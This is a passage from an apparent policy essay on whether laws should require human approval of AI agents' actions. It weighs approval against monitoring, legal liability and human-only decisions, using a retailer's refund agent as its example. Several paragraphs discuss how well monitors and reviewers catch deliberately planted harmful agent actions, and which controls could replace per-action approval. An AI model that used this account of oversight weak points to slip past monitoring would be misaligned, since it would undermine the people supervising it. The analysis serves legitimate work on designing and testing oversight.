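One reply is that the alternative may be the same algorithm without a reviewer. This is a reasonable defence of requiring approval, particularly for companies, which don't need public permission to automate refunds. It is less persuasive if approval changes a system's legal category. A retailer that was required to add an approval step would still have to follow every other rule on agents. But if the step made its agent legally a tool, those rules would no longer apply, and a worthless approval would leave customers less protected than no approval. Planted cases would supply some of the evidence Green asks for, but they wouldn't show whether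 the retailer should have used the algorithm at all.

Anthropic's objection is more practical. It considers approval of every action slow and not necessarily safer, so it prefers monitoring. IMDA partly agrees, calling continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, but it still recommends approval at important points.

A rule limited to those points might rarely interrupt people. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of Anthropic's own study, reports that only a tiny fraction of agents' actions were irreversible. Monitoring is also weakest for irreversible actions, because it can come too late.

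The testers' low catch rate in Anthropic's experiment casts doubt on narrow rules too, but the same standard should apply to monitoring. A company that wanted to replace approval with monitoring could plant harmful actions and show how many its monitors stopped in time.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that regulators' mechanisms for occasional oversight don't equip them to supervise agents and intervene when necessary. A regulator that inspected the refund system once a year would learn little about its approval or monitoring.

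### What approval is for when software reviews better

If the purpose of approval is to catch errors, a law should require whichever method catches the most. In many deployments, that may soon be software. A person could still handle the cases that the software blocks or flags as unclear. The retailer would then pass perhaps ten refunds a day to its employee, who could spend ten minutes on each. Planted cases could test the software and the employee together.

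Approval can also establish who is responsible without requiring a click for every action. Terminal 3's director approves the terms of a whole payroll run, and the credential records exactly what the director authorised. Ashurst says it is still unclear who is liable if an agent exceeds its mandate or misreads its instructions. A precise mandate would at least make it easier to prove that the agent had exceeded it. The law could then place the loss on the company or the developer by rule, without naming an employee. Khan reports that a California bill, AB 2575, would have protected health care workers from liability for harm caused by AI systems, which would have stopped their employers from using them as moral crumple zones.

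The remaining purpose is to have people make certain decisions, even if they make more mistakes than software would. An employee facing dismissal may reasonably want somebody to hear her explanation and take responsibility for the decision. Khan describes an Illinois bill, SB 3702, that lists nursing tasks AI may not perform, including triage and decisions to discharge a patient. Such a rule requires a person to make the decision, whereas an approval step lets software draft it and a person accept or reject it.

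Supporters of requiring human decisions should acknowledge that the requirement can harm people. If software would have sent fewer patients home too early, a rule that only nurses may discharge patients will harm some of them. The argument for human decisions is therefore stronger where people disagree about what a good outcome is, as in many dismissals, than where everyone agrees and the only issue is accuracy.

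Refunds belong mostly in the second group. A retailer could serve its customers well with an automated check, a review of a random sample, a daily limit signed by a named manager and a person who hears complaints about refusals. These controls might be safer than having someone click to approve 400 refunds. But nobody would authorise each refund, so the deployment would count as an agent if the refunds are consequential.
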